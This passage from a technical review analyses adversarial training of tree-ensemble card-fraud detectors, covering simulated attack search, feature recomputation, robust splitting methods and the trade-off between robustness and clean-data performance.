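| The 100 stays in the window | 3 | 560 | 186.7 |
| The 100 drops out | 2 | 460 | 230 |
| Average, as an ideal estimator would predict | 2.5 | 510 | 208.3 |

No card can have 2.5 purchases, and a sum of 510 divided by 2.5 is 204, not 208.3. So even the best possible estimators can produce a record that matches no history. Feature-space attacks are unrealistic for the same reason, but the problem is much milder here because the estimates stay close to values that real delays produce. Still, a tree that tests whether the count exceeds 2 would send the estimated record down the wrong branch if the true count were 2.

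The search for attacks makes such errors matter more. It tries many delays and keeps the one with the lowest fraud score, so it tends to pick delays where the estimates are wrong in the attacker's favour. Some successful attacks may then depend on feature values the fraudster could never obtain.

The errors could also make the trained model look better than it is. Only attacked frauds receive estimated values, and all of them keep the label "fraud". If the program doesn't round its estimates, a count of 2.5 can only come from an attacked fraud, and the model can learn to recognise it. The same estimators generate the test attacks, so the model would appear to resist delays when it had only learned to detect estimated values. Melo and colleagues don't say whether they rounded the estimates, and they report no test in which they recomputed the finished attacks' features exactly.

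A partial remedy is to estimate as few profiles as possible and calculate the rest. Zeng and colleagues similarly recalculate a loan's instalment from its amount, rate and term. A bank could round the estimated count and divide the estimated sum by it to get the mean. The record would then be consistent, though it might still be wrong.

### The other payments on the card

Moving or changing a payment also affects the profiles of later payments whose windows include it. If the cardholder buys something for 50 two hours after the 400 fraud, that purchase has a 24-hour count of 4 and a sum of 610. If the bank then moves the fraud to four hours after the purchase, the purchase should have a count of 3 and a sum of 210. The pipeline, as Melo and colleagues describe it, updates only the attacked payment, so the honest purchase would keep its count of 4 and sum of 610, which include a fraud that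 hadn't yet happened.

This hardly matters for a merchant with thousands of customers. For a card, the error depends on how many frauds occur close together, and card fraud often comes in series. According to *Development of New Methods for Detection and Control of Credit Card Fraud Attacks* (2025), an attack usually begins with several small transactions, followed by large ones. In a separate 2023 paper on generating extra fraud examples, Lunghi and colleagues predict later frauds from earlier ones.

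A second fraud of 400 follows an hour after the first. Its original 24-hour sum is 100 + 60 + 400 + 400 = 960. For two kinds of attack, the table compares the second fraud's correct features with those from a pipeline that treats each fraud separately.

| Attack on both frauds | Correct count and sum | Count and sum if updated separately |
|---|---|---|
| Cut both to 120 on the same card | 4 and 400 | 4 and 680 |
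| Cut both to 120 and move both to one new card | 2 and 240 | 1 and 120 |

In the first case, the simulated fraud looks more suspicious than a real one would, because its sum still contains the first fraud's original 400. In the second, it looks less suspicious, because each payment appears to be the new card's first. This gap grows with each payment in the series. The twentieth payment of 120 on a new card within a day would have a count of 20 and a sum of 2,400, but resetting each payment separately gives a count of 1 and a sum of 120 every time. A fraudster could get the simulated result by using a new card for each payment, but that would cost much more.

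### Another card has its own history

The reset is also correct only if the new card has no earlier transactions. This is true in one case that Melo and colleagues mention, in which a fraudster uses stolen online-banking details to generate new virtual cards. But a stolen physical card, or a stolen number that its owner uses regularly, already has the owner's purchases in its history.

If a card owner's purchases average 20 with a standard deviation of 10, a payment of 120 has a z-score of 10, which is far more suspicious than its 2.1 on the original card. A different owner might routinely spend 120. Lunghi and colleagues allow for this variation in FRAUD-RLA, where each attempt comes with a new set of values that the attacker can't control. Resetting every card to the same blank profile removes the variation, so the model learns to handle payments on unused cards, which may be a poor guide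 to payments on stolen cards in regular use.

A bank can do better because it can draw card histories from its own records. In their paper on the field's open problems, Lunghi and colleagues suggest that a fraudster with unlimited cards could learn how these histories are distributed. Since a card switch already copies another card's attributes, the program could also insert the fraud into that card's transaction history and compute the profiles from that history. The bank would want to keep some blank histories, because honest customers also start using new cards.

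### The cost of recomputing everything

Full recomputation removes the errors in the profiles, provided the program also updates the other affected payments. Melo and colleagues avoid it because it can require a lot of computation inside the training loop, but they give no timings. The amount of computation needed depends on the group.

Cards have short transaction histories. Among customers with more than five transactions a month in Carminati and colleagues' bank data, the median customer made 11 a month, and three quarters made 19 or fewer. Card payments may be more frequent, but a program can add up a few dozen amounts very quickly.

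The program also doesn't have to test every possible time, because a card's counts and sums change only when a payment enters or leaves a window. So for each past transaction and window length, Carminati and colleagues' attack tries one time just after the transaction and another just after it leaves the window. In the running example, if the cardholder buys nothing more, the 24-hour profiles change after 4 and 21 hours. The seven-day profiles change after 24 hours, 48 hours, 6 days and 4 hours, and 6 days and 21 hours. A delay of up to a week therefore has seven different outcomes, and the program can compute all of them exactly.

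Merchant features are harder to update because adding up a month of a large shop's payments again for every candidate would be far too slow. Gomes and colleagues describe a workaround for live systems that rereads the stored events whenever a new one arrives, so the computation grows quadratically. Their engine instead adds only the payments that enter a window and removes those that leave. It returned results within 250 milliseconds for 99.9% of events, even at a million events per second.

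But such engines depend on events arriving in order, and a bank deliberately breaks that order when it moves a fraud to an earlier day. Railgun either discards a payment that arrives too late or gives it a later timestamp, depending on the settings. Tangwongsan and colleagues' algorithm can update even a maximum in a fixed number of steps, regardless of the window's length, but it also requires events in order.

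Training doesn't have to work like a live system, though, because the bank already has all the data. It can sort each merchant's payments by time and store a running total A(t) of the amounts up to time t. The sum over any window is then

$$S = A(T) - A(T - w),$$

plus a correction for the payment that the attack moves. Finding the two totals among a million payments takes about 20 comparisons each. Running totals of counts and squared amounts give exact means and standard deviations in the same way.

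Melo and colleagues' data contain about 400,000 online frauds over 20 weeks, or roughly 80,000 in the four-week validation period if they are evenly spread. With 500 altered versions of each fraud, as in their random-search test, and 100 profiles per version, the program would look up about 4 billion pairs of totals, which one server could handle. Maxima and distinct counts need other data structures, however, and a feature plan written for live use may not support lookups at arbitrary past times. The paper doesn't show that exact recomputation was too slow, though the estimator may still have been the practical choice at Feedzai.

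The estimator is also slow, since every proposed delay requires a prediction for each estimated profile. Random-search runs with time shifts took four times as long as runs without them.

A bank could combine the two methods by using the estimator to search for attacks and then recomputing the features exactly for only the most promising one. This would take one exact calculation per fraud instead of hundreds, and the bank could discard any attack that no longer lowered the score. The training examples would then contain real feature values, as they should in a defence built from altered raw transactions, such as the one in *Fraud Detection Under Siege* (Paladini, Monti and colleagues, 2023).

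Melo and colleagues left time shifts out when they compared the remaining search methods, because of the extra running time, and used them in only some of the training experiments. Results without time shifts avoid the estimation errors, since the pipeline then needs neither the hourly table nor the profile estimator. They still depend on the blank history of a reset card and on treating each fraud in a series separately.

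## Finding attacks and retraining the trees on them

Attack propagation computes the engineered features of any altered payment, so the model can give it a fraud score. With tens of thousands of frauds, there are too many combinations of amount, hour, location and card to try them all, so an attack needs a way to search for good alterations. Melo and colleagues compare several search methods, then use the best one in a loop that attacks known frauds, adds trees to the model and attacks again.

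### Why gradients give no direction

Suppose a model has two trees. One adds 0.8 to the total if the z-score exceeds 4, which for the card in the running example means an amount above 173. The other adds 0.5 if the 24-hour sum exceeds 500. The card already has 160 in charges that day, so the amount must be above 340.

| Amount | Total from the two trees |
|---|---|
| Above 340 | 1.3 |
| Above 173, up to 340 | 0.8 |
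| 173 or less | 0 |

The gradient at 400 gives an attack no indication that 339 would be better, because lowering the amount to 399 leaves the total unchanged. But a program that tries one amount from each row will find the best one.

A real model has far more thresholds, but it still gives only a finite number of distinct scores. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, use this to find the smallest change that fools a set of trees. They turn each threshold test into a yes-or-no variable and pass the problem to an integer-programming solver. The answer is exact, but computing it can take up to an hour for one example, according to Yizheng Chen and colleagues, who developed the cost-aware trees.

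Testing tree models with a gradient-based attack can make them seem more robust than they are. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) attacked XGBoost models on four cybersecurity datasets. Their robustness index is the model's average accuracy as the permitted shift in each feature grows from zero to 0.3 standard deviations. On phishing addresses, accuracy without an attack was 0.981. The index was 0.980 under ZOO, which estimates gradients by making small changes to the inputs, and 0.362 under Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that increase the model's error. On each of the other three datasets, the index differed by at least 0.51 between the two attacks. Giving ZOO ten times as many steps on the phishing data made no difference.

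### Random, coordinate and greedy search

Melo and colleagues' baseline is random search, which starts again from the original payment on each trial:

1. For each field, or group of fields that must change together, toss a biased coin to decide whether to change it.
2. Draw new values for the chosen fields.
3. If the total cost fits the budget, propagate the change and score the payment.
4. Repeat, and keep the version with the lowest score.

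The coin favours leaving a field alone. Otherwise most trials would change nearly everything, and the search would seldom test inexpensive attacks.

Stochastic coordinate descent improves one payment step by step:

1. Start from the original payment and pick a field at random.
2. Try every category, or a grid of numerical values, within the budget.
3. Keep the best value if it improves on the current version.
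4. Pick another field, until each has had a turn.
5. Sweep through the fields again, and stop after a sweep that brings no improvement.

The "best" value can be the one with the lowest fraud score or the one with the largest drop in score per unit of cost. The two-tree model shows the difference if we use the trees' total as the score. Under the calibration in the section on costs, cutting the amount from 400 to 339 costs 1.1 and lowers the total by 0.5, or about 0.45 per unit of cost. Cutting it to 173 costs 5.6 and lowers the total by 1.3, or 0.23 per unit. An attack that picks the lowest score cuts the amount straight to 173, while one that picks the largest drop per unit of cost cuts it to 339 first, which leaves more of the budget for other fields.

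Greedy search compares all the fields before it changes any of them:

1. Try the grid of values for every field, changing one field at a time.
2. Make the single change that lowers the score most.
3. Repeat from the new version until no affordable change helps.

This takes more model evaluations per step than coordinate descent. It can also get stuck when a tree raises the score if either the amount or the location looks unusual. If both do, changing only one of them has no effect, whereas a random trial may change both at once.

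### Which search worked best

In the benchmark, random search had 500 trials for each case. Its success rate rose from about 20% to about 80% as the budget grew, partly because larger budgets allow card resets and switches. The rate levelled off well before the maximum budget of 100. Melo and colleagues left the slow time shifts out of the comparison with the other methods, so the budget in that comparison was capped at 82.

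Greedy search beat random search at nearly every budget. Both versions of coordinate descent beat random search only at the largest budget, though the version that weighs cost found better attacks than the lowest-score version at most budgets.

The cost table suggests why coordinate descent did poorly. Suppose the budget is 65 and the search happens to visit the amount, location and network first, making the largest change to each. That uses 26 + 4 + 3 = 33 units and leaves 32, one short of what a card reset needs. To make room for the reset, the search would have to undo part of the cut in the amount, which would raise the score, so the lowest-score rule prevents it. Greedy search considers the reset before using any of the budget, and random search starts afresh 500 times. The problem disappears at a budget of 82, because even a card switch fits alongside the largest changes to the other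 three fields. Coordinate descent finally beat random search at that budget.

An attack succeeds in this benchmark if it changes the model's decision, which depends on a cut-off that the paper doesn't give. If the cut-off was at a 1% false positive rate, the clean model caught 58% of frauds before any attack. Recall would then fall to about 46% if attacks succeeded on 20% of those frauds, and to about 12% if they succeeded on 80%.

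All these searches use the model's score after every trial, which a real fraudster would not see. If cutting a payment from 400 to 339 lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.7, the search can use that improvement, but a fraudster would see only another refusal and learn little. The simulated attacker also gets hundreds of trials without penalty. The success rates therefore measure how easily a very well-informed attacker could disguise a payment using only the permitted changes.

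### The training loop

Melo and colleagues put the best search method into this loop:

```
fit a LightGBM model to the clean training data
repeat
    pick a share of the training frauds and all the validation frauds
    for each picked fraud
        search for the raw-field change with the lowest score,
            propagating each candidate to the engineered features
        replace the original row with the altered row
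        keep the label "fraud"
    add trees to the model, with early stopping
    attack all the validation frauds again, using the new model
    measure clean pAUC, adversarial pAUC and attack success rate
until adversarial pAUC settles
```

Early stopping ends a round of boosting when more trees no longer improve performance on the validation data. Those data contain frauds disguised to evade the previous version of the model. The second attack is the proper test of the retrained model, because a good validation result may only mean that the new trees detect the old disguises.

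The two-tree model shows why old attacks become less useful after retraining. A small cut to 339 is enough to evade that model, so many altered frauds with a 24-hour sum just below 500 would enter the training data. New trees could learn to raise the score for such payments. The cut to 339 would then fail, but a cut to 173 or a fresh card might still work, and the bank can find out only by searching again with the new model.

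The earlier estimate of 80,000 frauds in the four validation weeks implies about 200,000 in the ten training weeks. Attacking 5% of the training frauds and all the validation frauds would take about 90,000 searches per round, nearly nine tenths of them for validation. That is too many for slow methods. Kireev and colleagues report 1 to 10 seconds per example for a graph search. At that speed, a round would take 25 to 250 hours on one processor. An exact solver that needed an hour for each fraud would take about ten years. A bank could instead attack a sample of the validation frauds. A sample of 8,000 would give a margin of error of about one percentage point on recall.

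### How many frauds to attack, and how often

Melo and colleagues tried two schedules, attacking either after a fixed number of boosting rounds or only after boosting had converged. Attacking more often keeps the examples up to date but takes more search time. Waiting for convergence makes more use of each batch of examples, though the later trees may learn details of attacks that no longer fool the model.

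They also varied the share of training frauds they attacked. On the validation data, a larger share raised adversarial pAUC faster in the early rounds, but the runs ended at similar values. The larger share also lowered clean performance. The configuration with the best adversarial pAUC lost only about 0.005 in clean pAUC, or 1%, at a budget of 30. They therefore chose a share of 5% for the main experiments, and trained to convergence between attacks. They don't give a separate reason for training to convergence.

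A small share also changes what the loop optimises. The min-max formula assumes that every fraud takes its worst allowed form. If q is the attacked share, the loop comes closer to

$$\min_\theta \Big[ L_{\text{legit}} + (1-q)\,L_{\text{fraud}} + q\,L_{\text{attacked}} \Big],$$

where the three terms are the model's total losses on legitimate payments, on frauds as they occurred, and on the same frauds after the strongest attack that the search can find. With q at 0.05, the model still learns mainly from ordinary fraud. A higher q makes sense for a bank that expects most fraudsters to adapt quickly.

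The paper doesn't specify whether frauds attacked in one round return to their original form before the next. If they don't, and each round draws a new random 5%, the share of training frauds that have been attacked grows each round, reaching about 40% after ten rounds (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A bank copying the method should decide deliberately whether to restore them, since the choice affects how much performance the model loses on clean data.

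Rajhans and Khawarev tested a simpler procedure that retrains each model only once. They used Square Attack to make altered copies equal in number to 25% of the training set, then added them to the original data. On the phishing data, XGBoost's robustness index against Square Attack rose from 0.372 to 0.755, and its clean accuracy fell by only 0.001. But the benefit was inconsistent. XGBoost gained only 0.075 on one of the network-traffic datasets, and a random forest trained on the phishing data became slightly less robust. Their attacks also change engineered features independently of one another, which they acknowledge can produce invalid records.

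### An earlier loop that weakened the model

Adding attacked examples during boosting is an older idea. Kantchelian and colleagues called it adversarial boosting and tested it on telling handwritten 2s from 6s. Before each new tree, they altered all 11,876 training images to fool the current model, changing at most 28 of the 784 pixels in each, and added the altered copies to the training data with their correct labels. Over 1,000 rounds, this produced more than 11 million altered images. The resulting model misclassified 0.20% of unaltered test images, compared with 0.25% for ordinary boosted trees.

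Later papers say that the method made the model less robust on some measures, and the original paper confirms this. The hardened model did better than the ordinary model when the attacker tried to change the fewest pixels, but worse on the other three measures: the total change over all pixels, the Euclidean distance and the largest change to any one pixel.

The losses are better established than the gain. The solver hadn't finished with the hardened model after a day, so Kantchelian and colleagues reported the best attack it found within an hour. A longer search could only have found a smaller successful change, so the hardened model may be weaker than it appears on all four measures, including the one on which it improved.

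Hongge Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, suggest that the early trees were the cause. Boosting never revises a finished tree, so the trees from the first few rounds keep their original weaknesses, and only later trees are trained on later attacks. In a neural network, by contrast, training on a new attack can change all the weights.

This may limit the gains from adversarial boosting, but it doesn't explain why robustness improved on one measure and fell on three. The choice of training attack explains that better. Training against large changes to a few pixels favors models that spread their reliance over many pixels, and these may be more sensitive to a slight change in all of them at once. The hardened trees were also deeper, with up to six levels of tests instead of four. Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025) found in *On the Efficiency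 of Training Robust Decision Trees* that deeper random forests tended to be easier to fool with small shifts on the larger datasets. Kantchelian and colleagues don't separate the effect of depth from that of the training examples.

The leftover-tree problem applies even more to Melo and colleagues' loop, because it starts from a complete model trained without any attacks. Later trees can compensate if they can distinguish disguised frauds from similar honest payments. For example, if the original trees lower a disguised fraud's total by 2, later trees can add 2 back. A bank could check whether the old trees matter by training a new model from scratch on the final training data and comparing it with the loop's model.

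The choice of attack matters for fraud too. A model trained to resist smaller amounts and new cards could become more vulnerable to changes not permitted in training, such as splitting a payment in four or moving to another shop. Testing with only the permitted changes would not reveal this. Rajhans and Khawarev did find that training XGBoost on one attack on network traffic gave it some resistance to two others, but all three attacks had the same limit on how far each feature could move.

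### Building resistance into each split

Hongge Chen and colleagues change how each tree chooses its splits, rather than retraining a finished model on attacked examples. Ordinary training picks the feature and threshold that best separate the examples. Their method assumes an attacker can move each feature by up to ε in either direction, and picks the split that does best after the most damaging moves.

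Suppose ten payments reach a node. Five are honest, with z-scores of 1, 2, 3, 3.7 and 3.8, and five are frauds, with z-scores of 4.2, 4.3, 4.4, 9 and 12. A split at 4 classifies all ten correctly. But with ε at 0.5, five of the payments are close enough to cross it, which gives 2⁵ = 32 possible arrangements. Checking every arrangement soon becomes impossible on real data, so the method checks four and takes the worst:

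| What happens to the five payments near the threshold | Correct with a split at 4 |
|---|---|
| They stay where they are | 10 of 10 |
| They all end up on the left | 7 of 10 |
| They all end up on the right | 8 of 10 |
| Each crosses to the other side | 5 of 10 |

A split at 6 gets 7 of 10 right in every case, because no payment is within 0.5 of it. The robust rule therefore prefers 6, even though this split misses three frauds when nobody attacks. (The actual method measures a reduction in the model's loss, not the number of correct answers.)

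This rule is too cautious for fraud, because the worst case for the split at 4 requires two honest customers to make their own payments look suspicious. If only the frauds can move, the worst result for the split at 4 is 7 of 10, the same as for the split at 6, and it does much better than the split at 6 when there is no attack.

Yizheng Chen and colleagues replace the single ε with the expert-rated limits described earlier, so each feature has its own interval. Their rules can also keep honest examples fixed, but in their main spam experiment the intervals applied to every example. To find a damaging arrangement, their program takes the uncertain examples one at a time and puts each on the side that makes the split worse. In their tests on four benchmark datasets, this method found a more damaging arrangement than the four-case shortcut did in at least 88% of the splits they examined.

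The table compares robust splitting with ordinary boosted trees. The first two rows use Hongge Chen's method and the third uses Yizheng Chen's.

| Data | Change needed to fool the model | Effect without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 5.2 times as large | Accuracy 98.0% for both |
| Genetic sequences (cod-rna) | 1.2 times as large | Accuracy fell from 96.5% to 88.0% |
| Spam links on Twitter | 10.6 times the cost | Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 96.5%; false positive rate rose from 0.9% to 4.1% |

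A false positive rate of 4.1% would be far too high for a card-fraud team. The team could lower the rate by raising the cut-off, but it would then catch fewer frauds, and the paper's main comparison doesn't show how many fewer.

Gerlach and colleagues' tests include online payments from the IEEE-CIS dataset. When an attack shifted the features slightly, accuracy fell to 0.03 for ordinary boosted trees and 0.41 for Hongge Chen's robust trees. Robust Boost, which minimises an upper bound on the loss under attack, had an accuracy of 0.78 with or without an attack. It took 47 minutes to train, while the ordinary trees took about two seconds.

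This apparently complete protection comes from an experiment that used no more than 10,000 payments and changed the balance between fraud and legitimate payments. Gerlach and colleagues also warn that a model can appear robust by mostly predicting the majority class. For example, a model that labels every payment legitimate already accepts every fraud, so no attack can make it accept more. Without recall figures, it is hard to tell how much of the 0.78 comes from detecting fraud.

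### One raw change, many features

Robust splitting considers one engineered feature at a time, but a fraudster who changes one raw field changes many features at once. For example, cutting the 400 payment to 120 lowers both the 24-hour sum and the z-score. Intervals wide enough to include this attack also allow the z-score to fall to 2.1 while the sum stays at 560, which cutting the payment can't do.

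This can make training reject a good test. Suppose a tree has already selected payments on this card with a 24-hour sum above 500, and the fraudster can change only the amount. The amount must then exceed 340, so the z-score must exceed 9.9, and a further test for a z-score above 4 would be safe from attack. The robust rule uses only the z-score's interval, which extends down to 2.1, so it treats the test as easy to evade. Narrower intervals would avoid this but would exclude both the large cut and the card reset.

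Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2019), in *TREANT*, similarly object that Hongge Chen's method chooses each split without considering the rest of the tree, while the attacker can plan a route through the finished tree. To keep the attacker from exploiting this, TREANT passes constraints from each split down to the next. In their experiments, the robust trees from Hongge Chen's method were easier to evade than trees trained by adversarial boosting, the reverse of what Hongge Chen found on digits. The two papers define the attacker differently, which may account for much of the disagreement.

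TREANT gives the attacker a total budget and a set of rules, each with a cost, much like Melo and colleagues' cost table. But each rule changes only one feature, so a card reset that affects 100 profile features would need 100 rules. If each rule cost 33, the reset would exceed any attacker's budget. If each cost 0.33, an attacker with a budget of 16.5 could make half of the reset's changes, although a real card can't be partly reset. TREANT is also slow, and in Gerlach and colleagues' tests on IEEE-CIS it repeatedly failed to finish training within the 48-hour limit.

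The loop that Melo and colleagues use avoids these difficulties because it trains the trees without a description of the attacker. The search changes the raw payment, propagation updates all the affected features together, and LightGBM trains on the resulting rows like any others. But the loop gives the bank no guarantee of robustness. As Calzavara and colleagues point out about adversarial boosting, training on a sample of attacks lowers the average error over that sample, but a fraudster needs only one attack that the search didn't find.

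## What the training buys under attack and costs on clean data

Since the loop gives no guarantee, the case for it depends on how the finished models score on unseen frauds. Melo and colleagues used 20 weeks of data from a payment processing network. They trained the models on the first ten weeks, used the next four for tuning and early stopping, and tested on the last six.

The experiment uses only the 34 million online payments, 1.2% of them fraudulent. Melo and colleagues computed the engineered features before removing in-person payments, so a card's profiles can still reflect what its owner spent in shops. If fraud was evenly spread over the 20 weeks, the test period contains about 122,000 fraudulent payments and ten million legitimate ones.

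With that many frauds, sampling error on a recall of 0.58 is about 0.003 either way. The true uncertainty is larger, because frauds on the same card resemble one another, but a loss of several percent is unlikely to be sampling error. Small differences between two trained models are harder to judge, since the paper doesn't mention repeating any training run.

### Results on the test period

The undefended model, the ordinary LightGBM model, has a pAUC of 0.42 and a recall of 0.58 at a false positive rate of 1%. pAUC is an average of recall, so multiplying it by the number of frauds gives the average number caught over the range of cut-offs.

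| Model and test frauds | pAUC | Frauds caught, of about 122,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended, no attack | 0.42 | 51,000 |
| Undefended, moderate attacks | About 0.29 | 36,000 |
| Undefended, very aggressive attacks | About 0.005 | 600 |
| Adversarially trained, no attack | 0.39 to 0.40 | 48,000 to 49,000 |

The second row shows a loss of about 30%, and Melo and colleagues describe the third as random guessing. The last row shows a loss of 4% to 7%, which is highest for the models trained on the most aggressive attacks. These percentages appear to be relative to the clean score, because Melo and colleagues report the loss in an earlier validation run as both 0.005 points and 1.0%. An adversarially trained model therefore misses some 2,000 to 3,600 more cases of undisguised fraud in six weeks than the undefended one.

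The table has no row for trained models under attack. Melo and colleagues plot those scores but don't give the numbers, and they describe the trained models as "significantly more robust". In the abstract, they say that the method can prevent drops of about 30%.

The paper also doesn't give budgets for "moderate" or "very aggressive". A budget of 30 is the natural candidate for "moderate" because it is the largest in the training experiments that rules out a change of card. But the paper elsewhere calls changes within that budget "small", so the 30% loss may come from a somewhat larger budget. The drop to chance most likely involves a reset or a switch, which requires a budget of at least 33.

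The collapse is surprisingly complete. By the earlier estimate, the model would still catch about 12% of all frauds under the most successful random search, whereas guessing would catch 1%. Greedy search found stronger attacks, which may explain the difference, or "random guessing" may loosely describe a pAUC that was only close to zero.

### Training against weak and strong attacks

Melo and colleagues expected that a model trained on strong attacks would also withstand weak ones. Every change that fits a budget of 30 also fits a budget of 82, so a model that withstood the worst attack at 82 would also withstand any attack at 30.

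The test only partly confirmed this. Training with larger changes protected against a broader range of attacks, but the model trained with a budget of 30 did better against small attacks than those trained with larger budgets. Melo and colleagues attributed this to specialisation, since a model trained on a narrower set of changes can fit that set more closely.

Two other things probably contribute. The model trained at 30 seems to lose the least on clean data, which helps it against very small attacks because they are nearly the same as no attack. The training examples also differ. At a budget of 82, the search for the lowest reachable score will usually produce a new card together with several other changes. It will rarely produce a fraud cut from 400 to 150 on its original card, so the model sees few such examples in training.

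A bank could draw a different attack budget for each fraud it alters for training, so that some are mildly disguised and others heavily. Melo and colleagues didn't try this, but evidence from lending suggests that variety helps. Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) found in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* that mixing several kinds of attack in training gave the most balanced protection.

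Training with budgets of 65 and 82 gave similar robustness, which Melo and colleagues attribute partly to both budgets allowing the same kinds of change. Under the earlier calibration, a budget of 65 allows a card reset, a new location, new network details and a cut in the amount from 400 to about 9. It still allows a cut to about 103 if a full card switch replaces the reset. A budget of 82 allows the switch and a cut to 8.

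These comparisons leave out time shifts. Melo and colleagues trained with them at only two budgets, 30 and 100, and report qualitatively similar results. This is expected at 30, where even a one-minute delay uses 9.8 units and the search must choose between a long delay and a large cut in the amount. The undefended model is fragile and the trained ones are sturdier even when no profile estimator is involved, so estimation errors can't be the main reason for either result.

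### Why validation showed a smaller loss

During tuning, the chosen configuration lost only about 1% of its clean pAUC. On the test period, the smallest loss was 4%.

Part of the gap comes from comparing different budgets. The 1% is for a model trained at a budget of 30, and the 7% is for models trained on the most aggressive attacks. But the difference in budgets can't explain the lower end of the range, because even the best trained model in the test lost about four times as much as the one in validation.

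Melo and colleagues don't discuss the difference. It may have arisen because they compared configurations and iterations on the same validation frauds they had already used to decide when to stop boosting. The models may also have aged. The test payments come from five to ten weeks after the end of the training data, and trees fitted to disguises of old frauds may go out of date faster than trees fitted to the frauds themselves. The paper contains some evidence of aging. In validation, a loss of 0.005 equaled 1.0%, which implies a clean pAUC of at least 0.43 even after allowing for rounding. The reported clean pAUC is 0.42, presumably on the test data.

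The 4% to 7% range is the better guide for a bank deciding whether to deploy such a model, because the bank will also be scoring payments newer than any it used for tuning.

### Why resistance costs ordinary performance

After a card reset, a fraudulent transaction has no card history and resembles an honest customer's first purchase with a new card. Adversarial training still labels it as fraud, so the model has to assign higher fraud scores to new cards in general.

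Suppose a bank scores 100,000 honest payments and accepts 1,000 false alarms, a rate of 1%. Of the honest payments, 2,000 are on new cards, and adversarial training pushes 300 of these above the old cut-off. To get back to 1,000 false alarms, the bank has to raise the cut-off until 300 honest payments drop below it. The bank then also misses some ordinary frauds with similar scores, including frauds that may have nothing to do with new cards.

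Adversarial training should reduce performance on clean data more when the attacker can change more of what the model relies on. Zeng and colleagues use this same overlap to explain why some detectors are easier to attack. At a budget of 30, a low amount becomes weaker evidence that a transaction is legitimate, but the model can still rely on the number of recent purchases on the card. At 33 or more, the attacker can wipe out every card profile with one change. This fits the finding that the models trained on the strongest attacks lost the most performance on clean data.

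The altered frauds replace the originals, so having fewer unaltered examples could also contribute. But only 5% of the training frauds are replaced, roughly 10,000 out of 200,000, which is too few to matter much unless the replacements build up over many rounds.

Some of the loss may be avoidable. Melo and colleagues tuned LightGBM's settings for the undefended model and reused them for all the others. A model that has to detect both ordinary and disguised fraud might need more leaves per tree or a different learning rate, and the paper lists a wider search of these settings as future work. On the IEEE-CIS payments, Gerlach and colleagues saw some models lose accuracy as they gained robustness while others did not, so the trade-off isn't inevitable for tree models.

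### When the trade pays

Whether a 7% loss is worth accepting depends on how many fraudsters disguise their payments. Call the disguised share of frauds s. The simulated attacks leave honest payments alone, so the cut-off that gives a particular false positive rate stays where it is for each model, whatever s may be. At that cut-off, recall is a weighted average of the recall on ordinary frauds and the recall on disguised ones. The same holds for pAUC, which averages recall over cut-offs:

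$$\text{pAUC}(s) = (1-s)\,C + s\,A,$$

where C is the model's clean pAUC and A is its pAUC when every fraud is attacked.

Let L be the clean loss, meaning the undefended model's C minus the trained model's. Let G be the gain under attack, the trained model's A minus the undefended model's. Training pays when sG exceeds (1 − s)L, and the two are equal at

$$s^* = \frac{L}{L+G}.$$

The highest clean loss is 7% of 0.42, or 0.029. Moderate attacks lower the undefended model's score to 0.294. The trained model's score under attack has to be assumed, and 0.38 is fairly generous. Training then gains 0.086 under attack, so the two models break even when 0.029/(0.029 + 0.086), or about 25%, of frauds are disguised. If one fraud in ten is disguised, the undefended model still leads by 0.407 to 0.390. If half are, the trained model leads by 0.385 to 0.357.

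Very aggressive attacks lower the break-even share because the undefended model scores almost zero under them. If we also assume that the trained model scores 0.35 under such an attack, the gain is 0.345 and the break-even share is about 8%.

The published results limit how favourable the assumption can be. Melo and colleagues point out that a model's pAUC under attack can't exceed its clean pAUC, because the search never makes a fraud easier to detect. With a 7% loss in clean pAUC, the pAUC under attack can be at most 0.391.

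| Attack | Trained model's pAUC under attack | Break-even share of disguised frauds |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0.391 (ceiling) | 23% |
| Moderate | 0.38 (assumed) | 25% |
| Moderate | 0.34 (assumed) | 39% |
| Very aggressive | 0.391 (ceiling) | 7% |
| Very aggressive | 0.35 (assumed) | 8% |
| Very aggressive | 0.20 (assumed) | 13% |

At the ceiling, the formula reduces to the clean loss divided by the undefended model's loss under attack, which gives minimum shares of 7/30 (23%) and about 7/99 (7%). If the clean loss is 4%, the minimum shares fall to 13% and 4%.

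This ratio also applies to fraudsters who know less than the simulated attacker. If real disguises lowered the undefended model's pAUC by only 10%, an adversarially trained model with a 7% clean loss would be worth using only if at least 70% of frauds were disguised. If disguises lowered it by less than 7%, the trained model would never be worth using.

Nobody seems to know what share of real fraud is adaptive. Lunghi and colleagues write that the literature lacks proper assessments of the risk from adaptive fraudsters. The clean test gives a small hint, because its frauds were committed by real criminals, some of whom had presumably been changing amounts and cards to get past existing checks. The adversarially trained models did worse than the undefended model on those frauds, so any adaptation in those weeks didn't resemble the simulated attacks closely enough, or often enough, for the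 training to help. But the criminals faced the defences in use at the time. They couldn't probe the experiment's undefended model, and might have found its weaknesses if a bank had deployed it.

The break-even share can also be read as a length of time. Suppose a bank keeps a model in service for 26 weeks with a steady flow of fraud, and at some point all the fraudsters start using a new disguise. A break-even share of 8% then corresponds to about two weeks of disguised fraud before the bank stops it, and 25% to six and a half weeks. Chargebacks take time to arrive, so a bank could easily go two weeks without noticing. A bank that retrains often, or can switch to an adversarially trained model held in reserve, has less need to accept the loss on clean data all year.

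### Counting money instead of frauds

The pAUC gives every fraud the same weight, whatever its size. This matters because cutting the amount is one of the simulated attacker's main options. A model that learns to catch a payment reduced from 400 to 8 saves the bank 8, but its worse performance on clean data may let through an ordinary fraud of 400.

If an ordinary fraud costs the bank v on average and a disguised one costs w, and if the amounts don't affect which frauds each model catches, the break-even share becomes

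$$s^* = \frac{L\,v}{L\,v + G\,w}.$$

In the moderate case, again with an assumed pAUC of 0.38, the break-even share rises from 25% to 53% if the average ordinary fraud is 400 and the disguise reduces it to 120. In the very aggressive case, the share stays at 8% if the fraudster uses a new card and still takes the full 400, but rises to 81% if the disguise also cuts the amount to 8.

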